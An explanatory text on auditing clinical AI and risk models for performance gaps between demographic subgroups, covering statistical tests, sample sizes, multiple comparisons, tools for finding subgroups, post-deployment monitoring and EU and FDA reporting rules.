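An audit should check combinations of characteristics, because checking each one separately can hide differences. Suppose a model is tested on 100 ill people in each of four groups and catches 90 Black men, 70 Black women, 70 White men and 90 White women. Its sensitivity is 80% for each race and each sex, yet it misses three times as many Black women as Black men. Kearns and colleagues call this kind of problem fairness gerrymandering.

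The number of possible groups grows quickly as an auditor combines traits. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 combinations of all three traits, or 89 groups if the auditor also counts broader ones such as "women" or "Black people over 75". Few audits have enough data to test all of them well, so the auditor has to say in advance which groups matter most, perhaps because earlier models failed them or because they will make up many of the patients. It also helps to write down how large a gap would matter in practice.

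### Estimating errors and testing the difference

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group could have behind a given average:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *overall sensitivity*) ÷ *group's share of the cases*

Walston's team apply it to a commercial product for reading chest X-rays, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies. If women were 47% of the cases, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the cases, it could be zero. (Walston's team use the group's share of all patients rather than its share of cases, which gives the same answer if the disease is equally common in every group.) The average can't rule out these worst cases, though nobody suggests that the product performs this badly for any group.

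So the auditor has to measure each group, and more cases give a more precise result. If a model catches 85 of 100 ill people in a small group, its sensitivity there is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 91%. If it catches 1,530 of 1,800 in a large group, the sensitivity is also 85%, but the interval is only 83% to 87%.

Now suppose the hospital wants a sensitivity above 80%. The two groups have identical estimates, but only the large group's is significantly above 80%, because the small group has fewer cases. This difference in significance doesn't show that the model works for one group and fails the other.

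An audit can just as easily miss a real difference if it only tests each group separately against a threshold. If sensitivity were 95% among 1,800 cases in the large group and 87.5% among 200 cases in the small one, both would be significantly above 80%. But chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 7.5 points between samples of this size (P < 0.001), so the model does work less well for the small group.

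To avoid both mistakes, the auditor has to test the difference itself. If the model catches a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ cases in one group and *p*₂ of *n*₂ in the other, and *p* is the share it catches in both groups together, then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If the model's true sensitivity were the same in both groups, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of audits. Suppose the model catches 178 of 200 cases in one group and 160 of 200 in the other. Then *z* is 2.5, P is about 0.01, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 16 percentage points. The groups' separate confidence intervals (84–93% and 74–85%) overlap slightly, so someone who checked only for overlap would miss the difference.

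Genetic studies also need to test the difference between groups directly. Okorie's Alzheimer's risk score, built from European data, had a significant odds ratio in admixed Americans (1.17) but not in people of African ancestry (1.08). A rough test based on the published confidence intervals gives a P-value of about 0.2 for the difference, so there is no evidence that the two groups differ, even though only one result was significant.

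### How many cases an audit needs

Only people who have the disease count towards sensitivity. Suppose that the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With equal numbers of cases, and *p* now standing for the average of the two sensitivities, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

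If 10% of people have the disease, the auditor needs about 2,000 people from each group to include about 200 who are ill. If the smaller group is a tenth of the population, an ordinary sample would need about 20,000 people to include 2,000 from that group.

That sample is larger than necessary, because it would also include about 1,800 ill people from the large group, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity for that group very precisely. The audit would then need only 100 to 120 ill people from the other group for 80% power, so a total of 10,000 to 12,000 people would be enough. Recruiting 2,000 people from each group would reduce the total to 4,000.

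The auditor could also start with 200 people from each group who are already known to be ill. This design measures only sensitivity, and it can mislead if doctors found some of the cases with the model's help, because cases the model missed would be under-represented.

Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. Telling 85% from 90% takes nearly 700 ill people per group.

Many published studies are too small even for the simpler goal of estimating sensitivity in each sex. Walston's team calculated that estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes 139 ill people of each sex, or about 2,800 people in all if 10% have the disease. One tuberculosis study with that prevalence had 1,232 people. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets the team checked, 14 may have been too small to compare men and women.

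### Many tests and very small groups

An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent and no group really differs. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must reach P < 0.0025. At that stricter threshold, telling 80% from 90% sensitivity would take about 380 ill people per group instead of 200.

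The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor ranks the P-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The auditor then finds the last P-value in the list that is below its limit, and reports that result and every result before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to about 5%. The method suits a first screen whose findings someone will check on new data.

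Some groups are too small for any test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where that limit lies. Suppose a model turns down half of all applicants. If it treated a group of four like everyone else, it would still turn down all four by chance 6% of the time, so no result for that group could reach the 5% level. A group of five could reach it only if the model turned down all five.

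Above that limit, the chance of finding a real gap rises gradually with group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation with a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120.

An auditor can combine small groups, but those groups may differ from each other. For example, ε4 may affect Chinese and Japanese people differently. Partial pooling instead keeps the groups separate and moves each group's estimate towards the average, with the largest shifts for small groups. If a model caught 6 of 10 ill people in a small group and 85% of ill people overall, partial pooling might put its sensitivity for that group at about 79% instead of 60%. This is usually a better estimate, but if the model really does catch only 60% of cases in that group, it hides most of the problem, much as a pooled risk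 model hides a group difference in the effect of ε4.

So an audit needs a way to report that it could not tell. Suppose the auditor decided in advance that a gap of less than five points would not matter:

| 95% interval for the gap | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 points | The groups differ, by an uncertain amount |
| −2 to 3 points | Any gap is too small to matter |
| −8 to 14 points | Could not tell |

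The second and third results are both "not significant", and an audit that reported only P-values would treat them alike. For example, in artificial patient data from Roy's team, the largest gap in error rates between age groups was 11 percentage points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases they simulated. But the smallest age group had only about 30 ill people, and they estimated that the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

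That estimate is rough, because several other gaps were below their own limits but still significant for all 16 diseases. It is still much more informative than reporting only "no significant difference by age".

For groups that stay unresolved, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends collecting more data, pooling, or using other kinds of evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff apply its results. For example, the people who examined the American hospital program could have questioned its use of cost as a stand-in for illness before counting any patients.

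### Comparing people with similar inputs

Once an auditor has established a difference, the next step is to look for its cause. One possibility is that the groups have different mixes of inputs. To test this, the auditor can reweight one group to match the other's mix and check whether the gap remains.

The earlier worked example shows how this works. In the large group 25% of people carry ε4, and in the small group 36% do. The auditor counts each carrier in the large group as 1.44 people (36 ÷ 25) and each non-carrier as 0.85 (64 ÷ 75). The clinic flags every carrier and nobody else. The table gives its sensitivity in two situations, one in which ε4 has the same odds ratio in both groups (3.46) and one in which the odds ratio is lower in the small group (2.18):

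| | Large group | Large group, reweighted | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect of ε4 | 48% | 61% | 61% |
| Weaker effect in the small group | 48% | 61% | 52% |

Reweighting removes the gap in the first row, so the mix of inputs explains all of it. In the second row, the clinic's rule looks slightly better for the small group in the ordinary comparison, but nine points worse after reweighting. This is because the same number of carriers accounts for fewer cases in the small group than in the large one.

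Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble each group in turn, and show that the auditor can also match on other variables. Matching on the predicted risk tests whether people with the same score fall ill equally often in each group. In Californian census data, matching on the inputs explained much of the gap between racial groups in predictions of income, but generally did not explain the gaps in predictions of who had public health insurance. This suggests that the relationship between the inputs and insurance coverage differed by group.

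Pfohl's team point out a serious weakness in the method, which is that a bad model can pass. Suppose a model ignores an important symptom that is common in one group and rare in another. It misjudges everyone with the symptom equally badly, so matching patients on symptoms makes the gap disappear. Better developers could have removed most of those errors, which fall more heavily on the group where the symptom is common. An auditor who finds that differences in inputs account for a gap still has to ask whether a better model would shrink it.

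Reweighting also requires people with similar inputs in both groups. If some members of the small group resemble nobody in the large one, no weighting can provide a comparison for them.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

An audit that checks only groups listed in advance will miss some groups. Search tools look through combinations of recorded characteristics to find groups for which a model does badly. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents one adapted from methods that psychologists use to find unfair exam questions.

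FairTree's better version sorts the test cases by a characteristic, such as age, and keeps a running total of how far each error is above or below the average error. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays close to zero. If the model scores young people too low and older people too high, the total drifts away from zero and then returns. When the drift is larger than chance would produce, the program splits the cases at the turning point and repeats the search within each part. It also reports whether predictions for a group are consistently off in one direction or more scattered.

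Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay grades and compared it with the existing tool SliceLine. With 500 essays and a moderate planted bias against half of the writers, FairTree detected the bias in 94% of runs. SliceLine's default setting never found anything at any sample size. A more sensitive setting did, but with 100 essays it also flagged a group in 94% of the runs that contained no bias. With 1,000 essays, this false-alarm rate fell to 3%. Debelak designed both FairTree and the simulations, so SliceLine might do better in other tests.

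FairTree also has limits. When a bias of similar size affected only 50 of the 500 writers, it detected the bias in about a third of runs. In another simulation, the grader was biased against one essay topic that girls and boys chose at different rates. FairTree detected bias in every run but identified the topic as the cause in only two-thirds of them. A search can find a characteristic that is only correlated with the real cause, just as race can be correlated with local ancestry.

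An auditor should search for group differences in one half of the data, then measure any that turn up again in the other half, because the worst of many groups often looks bad partly by chance. A gap that persists in the second half is probably real. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that none exists, since the search may have had too little data or lacked the characteristics that define the affected group.

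Developers can also build the search into the model. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a standard called multicalibration, for which developers choose a large collection of groups that may overlap. The model meets the standard if, among members of each group who get the same predicted risk, the share who fall ill is close to that risk.

To get there, a program looks for a group and a predicted risk that do not match, corrects the prediction for those people, and looks again. In the worked example, it would find that carriers in the small group have a predicted risk of 26.6% and an actual risk of 19.5%, and would lower their prediction by 7.1 points. Each such correction reduces the model's average squared error by

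*share of people affected* × (*size of the correction*)²

which here is 0.036 × 0.071², or about 0.0002. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so if the program ignores tiny groups and tiny mismatches, it has to stop after a limited number of corrections.

Multicalibration is a stronger guarantee than calibration by race and by sex separately, because it can cover every combination of traits that is large enough. It does not equalize sensitivity or false-positive rates across groups, and accurate risk estimates generally make those rates unequal when base rates differ. It also covers only groups that the recorded data can define. If nobody had measured local ancestry, a model could be multicalibrated for every combination of race, sex and age and still be wrong about people whose ε4 lies on a stretch of European-ancestry DNA. When there are very many combinations, checking each one may be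 impractical, so programs use shortcuts that can miss some.

### Clusters of X-rays

Bissoto's team tried to find hidden subgroups without using recorded characteristics. They described each chest X-ray with a general-purpose image model, added the heart model's prediction, and used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups. They formed the groups on one set of X-rays and measured errors on another.

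Sensitivity varied far more across the clusters (10% to 98%) than across the recorded groups (39% to 60%), which were defined by sex, age, race, weight, other findings or the type of image. Technical details of an image, such as the direction of the X-ray, matched the clusters much better than patients' race or sex did.

But part of this contrast arises because the program used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images with high predictions together. In one such cluster, the model flagged nearly everyone, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate were both 98%. Sorting patients by score and taking the top of the list would produce a similar "hidden subgroup". The extreme figures therefore do not show that some type of patient gets predictions this bad.

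Other clusters are more useful. One contained many men with a high body mass index, and the model's sensitivity there was 10% (interval about 0% to 20%). Another contained many patients with pacemakers. After the team retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy people correctly cleared) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

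Separately, the team added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so they knew the true subgroups. The program separated all four combinations of marks. This is good evidence that clustering can find strong visual patterns, but real patterns are usually fainter. When the team described the images with a medical model instead of a general one, the program formed different clusters, including one of older patients in which sensitivity was 17%. There is no single correct set of clusters, and a specialist has to look at the images to decide what those in a cluster have in common.

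### Audit tools that fail without warning

Roy's team tested what happens when an audit tool's assumptions are wrong. They generated artificial records for 16 diseases, three times each, and planted a known fault. In some runs, an input misled the model about a disadvantaged group. In others, about 40% of uninsured patients had the wrong outcome in their records.

Their tool was meant to tell these faults apart. It changed the suspect inputs to values typical of another group and measured how far the predictions moved. It also measured how often predictions disagreed with the records. When the team specified the suspect inputs, the tool was right in all 144 cases, including 48 with no fault.

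The tool was then given the wrong list of inputs. A misleading input was present in all 48 runs, but the tool reported no material disparity in 36 of them and gave faulty records as the cause in the other 12. Its output was the same as it would have been for a fair model. When both faults were present, it always named only one, because it could give only one answer.

These data are artificial, so the failure rates are not estimates for real hospitals. In a real audit, too, an auditor who finds no effect of the suspected causes has ruled out only those causes, and the report should list them. Rajabli and colleagues' test of global ancestry had the same limit.

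### Repeating the audit

Correcting one kind of error in a model can leave another in place. Roy's team adjusted each group's predicted risks to match its observed outcomes. This improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but it reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced that gap in every run. A developer who adjusted the risks and checked only calibration could have reported success even though the gap in missed cases had grown.

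Aslam and colleagues recommend measuring the same groups again after every repair, with the same definitions. They tried several standard repairs on their face models, such as training them on more examples from rare groups. Some of the worst gaps shrank, but no method removed them consistently across photograph collections and model types.

Gaps can also widen after a hospital starts using a model, because its patients or its record-keeping change. Roy's team tested CUSUM, a standard alarm for this. After every 1,200 patients, CUSUM measures the gap between two groups, subtracts the usual gap and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

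Suppose the usual gap is 20 points, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 31, values close to the team's settings. If the gap jumps to 30 points, the total grows by 9.5 with each measurement and the alarm sounds at the fourth, after 4,800 patients. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

At the team's middle setting, the alarm detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms. All of the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A limit that works well at one hospital may therefore work badly at another, so each hospital would have to set its own using data from a period when nothing was wrong.

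### The case against group labels

Most of these steps require recording patients' race, sex or income, which has drawbacks. The records can leak or be misused. Some patients decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. The categories are crude, and an unexplained gap between racial groups can encourage people to think that race itself is the cause. Bissoto's team add that labels may miss what affects a model's performance. They argue that dividing chest X-rays by sex has limited value, because differences in errors often come from tubes and other devices that are more common in one sex.

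Gaps between groups remain even when the labels are removed. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know which patients were Black to show that a hospital program underrated Black patients' needs. Race is also the right label for some questions, such as whether a hospital discriminates by race.

An audit may need only a few hundred volunteers with the disease in each group, so a hospital would not have to record everyone's race. The model does not have to use the group labels, and the people who run it do not have to see them.

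Guessing group labels from names or addresses is a poor substitute for having them, because wrong guesses can shrink the measured gap. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another of equal size, and the guess is wrong for 20% of people in each. The measured sensitivities would be 88% and 82%, so a ten-point gap would look like a six-point one.

The objections are strong reasons to look beyond group labels for technical and clinical causes. They are weaker reasons not to collect labels at all, because without them an auditor cannot find out whether the model treats those groups differently.

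### What regulators require and companies report

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the most explicit requirements. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, must use data that represent the people the system is for and examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. They must also state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. But it does not specify which error to compare, how many people to test or how large a gap is acceptable.

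Most of these duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a regulation passed this year postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems without changing the requirements on data. The new deadline is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

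In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that no predefined standards govern what developers must report about the effectiveness and risks of AI devices. Walston's team conclude that neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

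In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule set no standard for error rates by group. The hospital program that Obermeyer's team examined did not use race as an input, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it.

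Few developers publish results by group voluntarily. Lin's team read the FDA's public summaries of devices, and Walston's team read published studies of commercial AI products for radiology:

| | Total | Results for any groups | Results by race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | 691 | 60 (8.7%) | 17 (2.5%) |
| Walston and colleagues: studies published from 2010 to 2024 | 545 | 77 (14%) | 8 (1.5%) |

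Walston's team counted only studies that also reported the number of patients in each group. Developers may have given the FDA results that the public summaries leave out, so the agency could know more than the first row shows.

It is unclear whether reporting on groups is improving. Lin's team found results for at least one kind of group in 19% of the summaries from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% before. Walston's team found no significant improvement over time in published studies. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. The race or ethnicity of the people tested was stated in 26 of the summaries (15.5%), compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023. This information is useful, but it does not show how well the device worked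 for each group.

Even developers who wanted to report results by race often had too few people in their samples to do so reliably. Among the devices in Lin's study whose summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 10% of them were ill, that would be about 30 people, and about three of those would belong to a group that made up a tenth of the sample.
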